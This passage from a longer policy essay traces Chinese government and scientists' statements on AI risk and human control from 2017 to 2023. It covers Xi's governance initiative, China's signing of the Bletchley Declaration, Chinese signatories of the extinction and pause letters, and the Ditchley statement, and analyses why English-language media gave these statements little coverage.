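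Zhang's speech to the Council did not bind any government, including China's, but it did draw notice. The Canadian outlet Global News (2023) put his comparison of AI to a "runaway horse" in the first sentence of its report.

### Xi's initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a forum in Beijing on the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure and trade abroad. The full text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), says that "R&D entities", meaning research institutes and companies, should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It also says they should make AI more explainable and predictable, and build systems that people can review and monitor.

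As Sheehan points out, the clause echoes the norms of 2021 and makes human control a principle that the top leadership endorses. Lower officials could no longer easily dismiss it as a concern of only one ministry's advisers. The United Nations also circulated the initiative as a General Assembly document, so it reached an audience beyond China's ministries and partners.

But the clause now contained less than in either earlier text. It no longer included the committee's rights to withdraw from AI and switch it off, or the Geneva text's references to worst cases and premature use. In 2022 China had asked governments to require developers to keep control, but now it only asked developers to do so, under a heading sentence in which China "would like to suggest the following". Brevity might explain some of these omissions, though the text covered a good deal else.

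Much of that was about other countries' conduct. China opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct a country's AI development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, which plainly included American limits on chip exports. It also wanted AI technologies to be publicly available on open-source terms. That is hard to reconcile with permanent human control, since anyone can copy an openly released model and run it where its makers cannot switch it off. CESI had noticed in 2018 that the spread of AI programs is hard to track, but the initiative does not discuss the problem.

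### What companies had to obey

The binding rules Chinese companies faced in these years came mostly from the Cyberspace Administration of China and mostly concerned content. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and those on deepfakes and other synthetic media in January 2023. They included *anquan* evaluations, which Sheehan explains were meant to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or infringed on citizens' economic or social rights. Someone reading in English might mistake these evaluations for tests of whether people could control a system.

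The regulator released its rules on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, on 13 July 2023, five days before Zhang asked the Security Council for a pause button. According to Concordia AI, the rules do not address loss of control. They were also looser than the April draft, because the regulator had dropped a requirement that training data and output be "truthful and accurate", and another that companies retrain a model within three months of reports that it had produced banned content.

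The rules also appear to have exempted research that is not open to the public. This makes sense for regulating content, because a model that stays in the laboratory cannot mislead the public. But it would leave a large gap in protection against loss of control, since a very capable system might become dangerous during training or internal testing. The science ministry, whose committee had written the 2021 control clause, co-signed the rules, so a regulator that cared only about content was not solely responsible for the omission.

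TC260's draft standard of October 2023 shows what an *anquan* review meant in practice. *AI Safety in China #4* reports that reviewers would check 4,000 items of training data by hand, at least 96 percent of which had to pass. They would then put 1,000 questions to the model, with a required pass rate of at least 90 percent. The list of risks began with violations of socialist values, as in the standards of 2025. A 90 percent pass rate would be a strange standard for whether a model obeys a command to stop, though it may be tolerable for offensive answers.

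In August 2023, legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a stricter approach in a model AI law, which had no legal force. It would have required developers of AI on a high-risk list to get a government permit, and according to Concordia AI, preventing loss of control was one of the criteria. Providers would have had to make sure that people could intervene or take over at any point while the system was running.

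The main exception among the binding rules was a system of ethics reviews that the science ministry and nine other departments finalised in October 2023, to take effect on 1 December. An institution doing AI research in ethically sensitive fields had to set up a review committee of at least seven people. The authorities also had to arrange an independent expert review before development began on some projects, including highly autonomous decision-making systems that pose risks to safety or health.

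This category could cover an early AGI, but it could equally cover a driverless lorry. Unlike the content rules, it applies during research. The same list also included algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, so the older concern with content remained.

### Why China signed at Bletchley

Two weeks after Xi's announcement, Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology and former AI researcher. Wu called for better management of technological risks, for AI to remain under human control and for developing countries to have more say in its governance. China, 27 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It also mentioned unintended problems in controlling AI.

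This was the clearest statement about advanced-AI risk that the Chinese government signed in these years. Others wrote most of it, though, and Sheehan notes that it placed no new requirements on the signatories.

English-language media widely reported China's presence. Reuters put China first in the headline of *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023), and RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster, led with Wu's demand in *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said he was pleased that China had signed the same text as everyone else, "which is a good start".

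Sheehan gives another possible reason why China signed. Chinese officials had often worried that other countries would write the rules for AI without them, and signing kept China in the discussions. China's public messaging about the summit fits this reading well. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) emphasised international cooperation and a larger role for developing countries. Ten days later, China's ambassador in London wrote in The Times about China's part in global AI governance, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Ambassador to the UK Zheng Zeguang Publishes an Article* (2023).

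The two motives are compatible, and Robin Li, the head of Baidu, expressed both in a speech in May 2023. He called for countries to cooperate to prevent loss of control over advanced AI. Concordia AI knew of no earlier public mention of the subject by the head of a major Chinese technology company. Li also said that one had to join the "cards table" to gain influence and an "entrance ticket to the global competition".

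Either motive would explain China's attendance, signature and speech at Bletchley, so they cannot show which one mattered more. Obligations at home would be better evidence. A government that only wanted a seat would have little reason to make its own laboratories test for loss of control, or to hold back a promising model that failed, especially if foreigners were unlikely to hear of it. The party's 2024 call for oversight of AI *anquan* is therefore relevant, though a call commits it to less than a rule would.

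China's conduct in negotiations would also help show whether its officials fear catastrophe or mainly want influence. Officials worried about catastrophe should want to discuss how to test models and when to stop training them, even in a small technical group with no prestige. If they mainly wanted influence, they would probably focus more on who belongs to the group and who chairs it. A refusal to accept foreign inspectors would be weaker evidence, because a government can fear both runaway AI and spies.

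At the time of the summit, the ethics review system was the best evidence of this sort available to outsiders. It was a domestic rule that imposed work on Chinese researchers, and the party's Central Science and Technology Commission had approved it. But it was not yet in force, and its effect would depend largely on how strictly officials applied it to the most capable models.

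## Chinese scientists' signatures and joint statements in 2023

Three scientists at Chinese institutions signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which came out on 30 May 2023, five months before the Chinese government signed the Bletchley Declaration. The statement is blunter than the declaration. Its one sentence says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and mentions pandemics and nuclear war as other risks on that scale. The statement made news around the world, but most of the early reports discussed below left out the Chinese signatures.

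### Who had signed by the end of May

The three scientists were:

- Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who now heads Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research;
- Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles;
- Zhan Xianyuan, an assistant professor at Tsinghua.

Their names were easy to find. On 31 May a member of an Australian mailing list posted the top of the Center's list in *Hundreds sign statement "AI is a doomsday extinction-level risk"* (Loosley, 2023). Zhang Ya-Qin was seventh, one place above OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Zeng was twelfth and Zhan thirteenth.

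A longer copy of the Center for AI Safety's page from the same day also lists Brian Tse of Concordia AI and two philosophers at Hong Kong universities. The rest of the list was behind a "Show More" button, so there may have been others. Surnames are a poor guide to where signatories worked, since several with Chinese names, such as Dawn Song of Berkeley, were at American universities.

By October 2024, the Center for AI Safety's list included more names from China, among them Cai Hengjin of Wuhan University, Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, a research director at SenseTime and a research scientist at ByteDance. None of these four is in the May 2023 copy, so they are weak evidence of what reporters could have noticed when the statement came out.

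The most prominent signatories of the May statement included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no current head of a Chinese AI company. Zhang Ya-Qin came closest. He knew the industry well but had left Baidu and could no longer make commitments on its behalf.

### What a signature meant

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, kept the text to 22 words so that people who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies could all sign it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) in the New York Times. The Associated Press made the same point in *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning* (O'Brien, 2023). It quoted David Krueger, a Cambridge computer scientist who had helped push for the statement, as saying he was not "wedded to some particular kind of risk".

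DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the sentence did not specify the risks, their severity, the remedies or who should provide them. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) noted that the Center's own list of dangers ranged from AI-designed chemical weapons to machines that evolve beyond human control. Someone could therefore sign because they feared terrorists would use AI, without expecting AI to escape its makers' control.

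Signatories had to accept that AI might cause human extinction and that the danger deserved attention from governments, which is enough to make the sentence a statement about advanced-AI risk. But they could sign without saying how likely extinction was or agreeing to stop building AI. Meyer (2023), in the Fortune article *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, suspected that this helped to attract company leaders, because the text avoided "any concrete actions" that might limit their options.

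The professors also signed as individuals. The list gives their employers, but Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese government did not sign.

Two of the three scientists soon made their views clearer. Zeng repeated the extinction warning at the UN Security Council in July, and in October Zhang Ya-Qin signed a much more detailed text warning that future AI systems might escape human control altogether.

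### The pause letter

Some scientists in China had already signed a more demanding document, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published it in late March. The letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

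In April the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* described the views of some signatories in mainland China and Hong Kong. The Indian magazine Communications Today reprinted the story as *Chinese experts back call by Musk, others for pause in AI race*, so it reached at least some readers beyond the Hong Kong paper's own.

Cai Hengjin, whose name also later appeared on the extinction statement, was the most worried. He thought AI might exceed people's imagination within "a couple of years", and said that nobody could "simply pray" that a smarter machine would still have compassion for humans. He proposed that people use the remaining time to evolve alongside AI in the metaverse and coach it to be good.

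Other signatories had more ordinary concerns. Zhang Yizhe of the Nanjing University of Science and Technology hoped for better coordination between large companies, worried about jobs, and did not agree with everything in the letter. Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean at the University of Hong Kong, talked about giving the university a semester to decide how students should use ChatGPT. Signing the pause letter is therefore weak evidence that a person feared losing control of AI, even though the letter raised that danger.

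Zeng and three colleagues also surveyed opinion in China within about a week of the letter. They received 566 anonymous answers to an online questionnaire and published the results in English as *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), a report from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance.

| Answer on a six-month pause | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 27.39% |
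| Pause research on all large AI models | 5.65% |
| Do not pause | 30.57% |
| A pause would not be effective | 29.51% |

Support for regulation was much higher. About 91 percent wanted a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance to cover every large model "used in social services". Among people who worked on large models, 81 percent agreed, although 46 percent opposed a pause. Zeng and colleagues concluded that most of these practitioners saw regulation as the solution.

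That conclusion may be right, but the question was easy to agree with. It did not specify what the framework would require, and it was about models in use rather than models in training. Also, 86 percent of respondents expected large models to have a positive effect on society.

Some supporters of a pause wrote that they feared a loss of control or even the destruction of the world, while some opponents called the proposal "just a show". As with Zeng's larger 2021 survey, the sample does not represent the Chinese public. About 92 percent of respondents already knew about giant AI models, and many worked in the field. But an English-language reader could have learned from the survey in April 2023 that people in Chinese AI were arguing about the letter in much the same terms as people elsewhere.

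### The first reports of the extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety did little to draw attention to its Chinese signatories. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) ends with 11 bullet points about notable supporters. The ninth is "AI professors from Chinese universities," without names, while the eleventh names a former president of Estonia.

Of twelve English-language reports from the first days, only two named a Chinese signatory. TechNode, which specialises in Chinese technology, named all three scientists in a one-paragraph item. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, for Australia's ABC, mentioned Zeng in the same sentence as Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known AI researchers. It also quoted Hendrycks, who called it "a promising sign" that prominent experts in other nations recognised the risks.

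Reuters covered the Chinese signatures in part of a sentence, which mentioned professors from institutions "ranging from Harvard to China's Tsinghua University". The Business Standard reprinted the story as *Experts raise 'risk of extinction' from AI*.

The other nine reports named no Chinese signatory and mentioned no Chinese university. Besides those already quoted, they include Time's story, Zahn's (2023) report for the American ABC, *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'*, and an NPR story on the site of a Minnesota station, MPR News' *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023). The ninth is the Associated Press story of 31 May about Xi's security meeting.

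| Report | Some other signatories it named | Chinese signatories | Noted Meta's absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNode | – | Zhang, Zhan, Zeng | No |
| Vincent (ABC, Australia) | Altman, Hassabis, Hinton | Zeng | No |
| Reuters, in The Business Standard | Altman, Hinton, Bengio | Tsinghua only | Yes |
| Roose (New York Times) | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei | None | Yes |
| O'Brien (AP, main story) | Altman, Hinton, McKibben | None | No |
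| Associated Press, 31 May | Altman, Hinton | None | No |
| DW | Hinton, Bengio, Grimes | None | Yes |
| Los Angeles Times | Hassabis, Altman, Hinton | None | No |
| Meyer (Fortune) | Altman, Tribe, Kaljulaid | None | Yes |
| Zahn (ABC, US) | Altman, Harris, Grimes | None | No |
| Time | Altman, Sutskever, Manyika | None | Yes |
| MPR News | Altman, Hinton | None | No |

More of these reports mentioned that Meta's researchers had not signed than mentioned that anyone in China had. The press release had pointed out Meta's absence, which may be part of the reason. But the reporters did not rely only on the press release. Time named Sutskever and Google's James Manyika, who were eighth and eleventh on the list, but not Zhang Ya-Qin, who was seventh. DW named the first five signatories in order, then skipped to celebrities, including the singer Grimes.

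Leaving out the Chinese names was a defensible news judgement. They were three of more than 350 signatories, less than one percent, and the surprising part of the story was that company leaders were warning about their own products. Few general readers would have recognised Zeng or Zhang Ya-Qin. The omission mattered mainly to readers who wanted to know whether China took such risks seriously.

The omission of the Chinese signatories mattered most in the AP story of 31 May, because that story was about China. It described the signatories as people "in the U.S.", which was wrong about both Zeng and Demis Hassabis, who was in London. The reporters mentioned that China had warned of the need to regulate AI "as far back as 2018", but immediately added that China had funded a vast expansion of the technology anyway. The story ended with Drexel and Kelley's line about Chinese recklessness and gave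 readers no reason to suspect that Chinese scientists had signed the same warning as Sam Altman.

Twelve reports are too few to measure Western attention. The sample includes two stories from one news agency and leaves out radio, television and most newspapers. Each report also counts equally, although newspapers and websites around the world reprint agency stories.

### The Beijing conference in June

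BAAI opened its annual conference ten days after the extinction statement. It was the first of these conferences to devote a full day of speeches to the risks of AGI, according to *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future*, a January 2024 article in Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based English-language magazine.

China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* reports that more than 200 scholars and practitioners took part, some of them online. The speakers included Hinton, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Max Tegmark of MIT, all of whom had warned about advanced AI. Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister who later represented China at Bletchley, spoke at the opening. His speech shows that officials were comfortable being seen at the conference, but not that the conference represented government policy.

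Altman spoke by video on 10 June. The state-run Global Times (2023) reported his prediction that AGI might surpass human expertise "in nearly every domain" within a decade. He said that aligning such systems would need the best minds from around the world, including China's. He asked for cooperation on rules and research, but did not propose a pause or a treaty in the remarks that made the news.

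Headlines abroad focused on Altman's request, including Bloomberg News' *OpenAI’s CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023) and ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking*. They were accurate, but they made it look as if an American was inviting China to the discussion, although a state-backed Chinese institute was hosting it and Altman was one of the guests.

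Like Western editors, Chinese outlets favored the famous foreign speakers. Synced's headline, *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), names no Chinese speaker, and Global Times also reported Altman's talk prominently. Global Times' follow-up, *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023), more broadly covered scientists who feared that AI might create uncontrolled risks, some of whom wanted an international legal framework.

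The listed speakers also included Yann LeCun of Meta, who had dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. BAAI had therefore organised a debate about catastrophic risk, which is better evidence of interest in the subject than of agreement about it.

### The Ditchley statement

In October a smaller group met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. The four conveners were Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Russell, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian who, like Yao, had won the Turing Award. Yao's part was especially significant because he had not been among the prominent signatories of the extinction statement in May.

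The group released its conclusions on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit. The title of the Center for Human-Compatible AI's announcement, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), gives the Chinese scientists the same prominence as the Western ones, unlike the Center for AI Safety's press release. Four of the 19 signatories held posts at Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Zhang HongJiang, the chairman of BAAI.

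Their statement is far more specific than the sentence of 30 May. It describes a "serious risk" that future systems may escape human control, and also warns that terrorists may soon be able to use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. It then makes several demands:

- Governments should require developers to register models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and should monitor large data centres.
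- Independent auditors should examine the most capable models.
- Governments should define "red lines" and be able to shut down any system that crosses one, along with all its copies.
- Developers should satisfy regulators that a system will not cross those lines, both before its release and, for the most advanced models, during training.
- Leading companies should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budget on safety.

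Some of these proposals would have been difficult for Beijing. Two weeks earlier, Xi's initiative had called for AI technologies to be publicly available on open-source terms, whereas the Ditchley group wanted open copies to be registered and a way to terminate them. The demand for checks during training also went beyond China's rules on generative AI, which appear to exempt research that is not open to the public.

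Registration was closer to existing Chinese practice. China had required companies to register certain algorithms since March 2022, mainly to control content. Jeffrey Ding told Sixth Tone that officials might one day use that registry to regulate AGI.

The group published its statement in English and Chinese, and the Chinese version is slightly stronger. In the English version, the signatories believe that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", while the Chinese version uses *jiang* (将), "will", instead of "may". The difference may be an accident of translation, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if Chinese participants had softened the text for readers at home. The Chinese text also uses *anquan* for both "information security" and "model safety", though the context leaves little doubt about which is meant.

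It is unclear who drafted which parts of the joint statement. Three Western organisations helped hold the meeting, and many of the demands were familiar from Western debates. A signature may show only that the signer was willing to accept the text. But Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin also convened the meeting, which took more effort than signing. In the announcement, Zhang called it "crucial" for governments and companies to invest heavily in research on the safety of advanced AI.

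### The joint paper and the share for safety

Yao also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with Xue Lan and a group of Chinese and Western researchers. The final version appeared in 2024. Xue chaired the expert committee that had advised the science ministry to keep AI under human control. He wrote as an academic, so the paper does not represent the committee's position, but few of the Chinese researchers who wrote such warnings held a post closer to policymaking.

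Sixth Tone reported that Yao, Xue and other Chinese academics signed a global call in November 2023 for a third of AI research and development funding to go to safety. It did not name the document, which was probably the joint paper, because Xue did not sign the Ditchley statement, which contains the same funding target. The magazine used the call as evidence against a belief outside China that the country was "uninterested in AI ethics and risks".

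Other proposals that month were more modest. Kai-Fu Lee, who had started an AI company in July, suggested that at least a fifth of researchers should work on safety. Zhang Ya-Qin called for 10 percent of capital to go to safety, although in October he had signed a joint statement calling for leading developers to spend a third of their research budgets on it. He may have meant 10 percent as a minimum for the whole industry, but signatories do not necessarily hold to every number in a joint statement.

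Even 10 percent would have been a large change. Fu Jie, a visiting scholar in Hong Kong and one of the few researchers in China working on AI safety, told Sixth Tone that he spent less than 30 percent of his time on it, partly because he could not find enough funding.

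## Why the statements drew little notice

The statements varied so much in rank, clarity and reach that an explanation can fit one group and fail for the next.

| Statements | Highest-ranking speaker | Kind of statement | Delay before an English version | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe, reliable and controllable" AI, 2017–2019 | Xi and the State Council | Ambiguous mentions of risk | 12 days for the plan, 5 for Xi's remarks, 5 to 6.5 months for the technical papers | China specialists; news reports covered the plan and Xi's session but mostly left out the risks |
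| Beijing and national AI principles, 2019 | The science ministry's expert committee | Mostly general ethics, with one clause on AGI | A few days at most | Technology press, lawyers and ethics scholars, few of whom mentioned AGI |
| Scientists' writing on AGI, 2016–2021 | Professors, one of whom had lectured to the Politburo | Advanced-AI risk | English abstract at once; full version of Gao's paper undated | A few specialists in China or AI safety |
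| Calls for human control, 2021–2023 | Xi | Human control, plus advanced-AI risk at Bletchley | 2 days for the 2021 norms; none for the UN speech or Bletchley | Specialists in 2021, general news in 2023 |
| Signatures and joint statements, 2023 | Professors acting as individuals | Advanced-AI risk | None | 3 of 12 early reports on the extinction statement |

Statements made before 2023 probably drew little notice mostly because English-language news rarely discussed catastrophic risks from AI then. The press's preference for famous people better explains why the signatures of May 2023 drew little notice. Slow translation explains very little, and distrust of China mainly affected how people judged statements they already knew about.

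These judgements rest on individual cases, because nobody seems to have counted how often Western news reported Chinese warnings about AI. The closest study, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020. It looked for four common ways of writing about AI: as a race between rivals, a source of killer robots, a threat to jobs or an economic gold rush. Only 2.6 percent of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI used any of the four. The data end before the 2021 norms and the study does not single out Chinese warnings, but its figures help to test several of the explanations.

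### Translation

Most of the delays in the table are only days long, but a quick translation did not guarantee readers. The 2021 norms still reached few people outside specialist circles. Zeng Yi even had an English article in the state-run Global Times the day after he warned the Security Council about extinction, according to the notes in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction.

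DigiChina translated the long 2017 plan in twelve days, which is quick for a translation but slow for a newspaper. In September 2017 the Chinese trade magazine 中国经贸聚焦 reprinted several articles about the plan under the title *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution*. In one, a news report, the writers said that China had released the plan "late on Thursday", so they were probably at work well before DigiChina finished. They quoted the State Council on national security and international competition, so they had access to at least part of the text. The language barrier therefore doesn't explain why they left out the line about safe, reliable and controllable development, which comes a few paragraphs later in the plan.

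Late translation may have limited notice of the 2021 Peking University paper, since the date of its full English version is unknown. But its abstract was in English from the beginning, and by February 2022, eight months after the paper came out, a Concordia AI researcher had described it in a talk in English.

A shortage of outlets seems a better explanation than a shortage of translations. DigiChina and ChinAI published translations, but mainly served people who already followed Chinese technology. Western essays reach Chinese readers more easily. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* reports that major Chinese technology and finance outlets cover Western essays on advanced AI, and that the essays remain freely accessible in China. The article describes a more recent period, but a translated American essay on superintelligence was already spreading on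 WeChat in 2015. Chinese essays had no comparable route to a large English-speaking audience.

### Ambiguous words

Ambiguity matters most for "controllable AI", the Chinese state's favourite phrase. After the dispute over banking technology, foreign executives had reason to think the phrase was about Chinese chips, and Xi gave no example to correct that impression.

Ambiguity does not explain why the extinction statement drew little notice. Its one English sentence names the danger, and readers did not need to know Chinese to see that Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng had signed it. Ambiguity also explains little about the Peking University paper. The translators' phrase "AGI security" may have kept people searching for "AI safety" from finding the paper, but anyone who did find it would have had difficulty misreading its prediction of inevitable catastrophe.

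The calls for human control were plainly worded but ambiguous. "AI must always remain under human control" could refer to runaway machines, weapons or legal liability, so an editor would have had some excuse for taking it for a platitude.

Unclear wording does not seem to have been the main problem, since clearer statements tended to attract less attention before 2023. The 2017 plan, with its vague phrase, received far more coverage than the paper in which Gao Wen and colleagues explained how an AGI might escape control.

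### Distrust

People can't disbelieve a statement they don't know about. The Associated Press reporters who placed the signatories of the extinction statement "in the U.S." had apparently either missed Zeng's signature or not thought it worth mentioning. They were not discounting it as propaganda.

Distrust could still have stopped people from looking for Chinese warnings in the first place, because they assumed there were none. Sixth Tone argues roughly this when it says that Chinese views are "poorly understood" because outsiders believe the country is uninterested in the risks. But people may also believe China is uninterested because they have never come across a Chinese warning about AI.

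Readers had good reasons to be suspicious of official texts, and Kelley's 2023 question about China's support for international standards, "Is it all for show?", was fair. But suspicion does not always reduce coverage. The possible hypocrisy of the Beijing principles was newsworthy in 2019, and it drew reporters to the clauses on privacy and away from the one on superintelligence.

The case for discounting scientists is weaker. They signed as individuals, and several signed alongside Western colleagues who had nothing to gain from Chinese propaganda. A sceptic could answer that no prominent professor in China speaks entirely freely. Bill Drexel, Kelley's co-author, told Time after the Bletchley summit that the Chinese authorities do not usually welcome petitions and demands, and that he would not be surprised if the Chinese side had cleared its plans with officials. He still called the combination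 of such a warning with a diplomatic summit "very interesting". *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall and Gordon, 2023) reported that Chinese warnings had surprised some observers.

A reader who doubts that Chinese scientists are independent has more reason to look into their warnings. A warning that officials approved is evidence about the government as well as the scientists, and scientists who signed one without approval took a risk.

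More exposure to the statements did not necessarily remove the distrust. In April 2025, the think tank where Drexel and Kelley had worked on their 2023 article published a discussion of American and Chinese diplomacy on catastrophic AI risk (CNAS, 2025). It still referred to "China's more dangerous AI safety culture", although its author plainly knew that Chinese officials discussed these risks.

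### Famous names

Journalists in the United States and Britain have long relied on a small group of AI experts. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites a study of 30 years of coverage in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70 percent of the media space in both countries. All other scholars, including those in China and at less famous American universities, shared the remaining 30 percent.

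Imbrie and colleagues found a similar preference for the powerful. Articles that used one of their four frames named political leaders and technology executives most often, and academics and computer scientists far less. In articles about competition, AI companies made up about 36 percent of the organisations mentioned, universities 5.5 percent and foreign governments 1.4 percent.

This fits the coverage of the extinction statement very well. Fame helped signatories get coverage more than a high place on the list did, and none of the three Chinese scientists was famous in the West.

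It is harder to tell whether the Chinese signatories received less notice because they were Chinese. Testing this would require comparing Zhang Ya-Qin with a Western signatory of similar standing who was equally unfamiliar to the public. James Manyika of Google comes fairly close. Time named Manyika but not Zhang, who was higher on the list. But this is a single case, and Manyika worked for a company that Time's readers knew well, whereas Zhang had left Baidu.

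A lack of fame also cannot explain why Xi's words on risk drew little notice. He was one of the four political leaders who appeared most often in the framed articles that Imbrie and colleagues found. His fame helped get the 2018 Politburo session into the newspapers, but the South China Morning Post left out his sentence on risk.

Editors paid more attention to a Chinese warning when it came with an event they were already covering, such as the Security Council meeting or the Bletchley summit. A set of norms on a ministry's website or a paper in an engineering journal came with no such event.

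### Did Western warnings fare better?

Before 2023, American news outlets published little about AI catastrophe from any source. Imbrie and colleagues' killer-robot category also included articles that mentioned AI alongside phrases such as "existential risk", "threat to humanity" or "human control". They found only 480 articles in this category in nine years, fewer than four in every thousand articles about AI, and many of those must have been about weapons. Their search would have missed articles that mentioned only superintelligence, but even several times as many articles would have been a small share of AI coverage.

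Other research supports this. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that coverage before chatbots dealt far more with productivity and efficiency than with governance or ethics. Later studies found that the tone was becoming more negative, particularly in North America. Extinction was still a minor theme. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) compares news about the harms of AI in six regions. In one of them, existential risks had a prevalence of 6.7 percent, compared with 50.9 percent for societal risks.

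A Chinese warning could go unreported in 2018 or 2021 for reasons that had nothing to do with China. The Peking University paper is more fairly compared with a seven-page article by American professors in an engineering journal than with a remark by Elon Musk. Few newspapers would have reported such an article in 2021. The Beijing principles may even have received more attention than a similar Western document would have, because some of the interest in them came from surprise that a Chinese institute had written about privacy at all.

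In Gao's case, the paper's Chinese origin probably did reduce the attention it received, because few people in the West knew who he was or what it meant to lecture to the Politburo. If an American scientist who had briefed the president's cabinet on AI had put his name to a prediction that an intelligence explosion would inevitably be catastrophic, some reporter would probably have picked it up, even in 2021.

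Chinese warnings became easier to notice after ChatGPT made AI risk a respectable subject, as they should have if timing was the main obstacle, but the change wasn't immediate. Most of the early reports on the extinction statement in May 2023 missed the Chinese names, and timing doesn't explain those omissions because Western interest was already intense. The Security Council meeting in July and the Bletchley summit in November brought official Chinese statements much more coverage.

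### Reading for a rival's ambitions

Many prominent people in the West called the 2017 plan a "Sputnik moment", as Ding recalled in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* in June 2023. The phrase refers to the Soviet satellite of 1957, which convinced Americans that they were falling behind. One explanation is that people who read Chinese texts to learn about a rival's ambitions noticed the goal of leading the world by 2030 and overlooked the clauses on risk.

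Headlines of the period encouraged that reading. CSET's *Mainframes*, an earlier study of how people write about AI competition, lists several about an "arms race". One from Bloomberg, "China is Winning a New Global Arms Race", is dated 6 November 2018, the day after DigiChina translated Xi's call for controllable AI.

The evidence from three commentaries on the 2017 plan is more mixed. The news report in the Chinese trade magazine's collection fully supports the explanation. It presents the plan as a challenge to American dominance and mentions American fears about Chinese investment, but not the risks of AI.

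An analytical essay in the same collection supports it much less. Most of the essay is about China's targets, talent and military uses of AI, but the second-to-last paragraph quotes "safe, reliable, and controllable" and describes China's plans for safety mechanisms, long-term challenges and displaced workers. Risk takes up little of the plan itself, so a full paragraph in a short essay is, if anything, more than a proportionate share.

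DigiChina's own analysts emphasized different parts of China's AI plan. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Paul Triolo and Graham Webster gave a paragraph to the risks and called the plan's attention to regulation and ethics "uncommonly foresighted". Rogier Creemers warned against seeing the plan merely as a "ploy for world domination", and complained that analysts mostly looked at how Chinese policy would affect the rest of the world. Elsa Kania's section, on innovation and national power, does not discuss the risk clauses. They had all translated the same text, so what each left out reflected the question they were trying to answer.

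The idea of a race was also less dominant in the news than its critics sometimes imply. It was the most common of the four frames Imbrie and colleagues counted, but appeared in only about 1.4 percent of articles on AI. About 30 percent of those occurrences came from three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire. The search counted any mention of AI close to words such as "competition" or "strategic advantage", so it could include a start-up's promotion of its own product. As a share of AI articles, the frame peaked in 2015, two years before the Chinese plan.

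Rivalry may still have dominated the much smaller body of news about AI in China, which Imbrie and colleagues did not analyze separately. They suggested that general outlets had converged on the competition frame while specialist ones such as Foreign Affairs had become more varied. That would fit the difference between the news report and the DigiChina analysis, but they inferred the convergence mainly by comparing two studies that used different sets of sources.

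China's own publicity did little to direct foreigners to the risks. Foreigners who thought Chinese state media mainly conveyed ambition were right. The trade magazine's collection also contains an interview that Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor, gave to Xinhua. It opens by mentioning people who see AI as "the harbinger of end times", then drops the subject and turns to why China will do well out of the technology.

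Some people in the West also stood to gain from the idea of an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how AI companies promoted the idea to American politicians. Evidence that Chinese scientists shared Western fears would have complicated this message, so its promoters had little reason to pass that evidence on. In 2025, the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, the head of Scale AI, Alexandr Wang, ran a newspaper advertisement that said "America Must Win the AI War". The advertisement came too late to explain anything before 2024, but Transformer says that executives like Wang had made these arguments for years.

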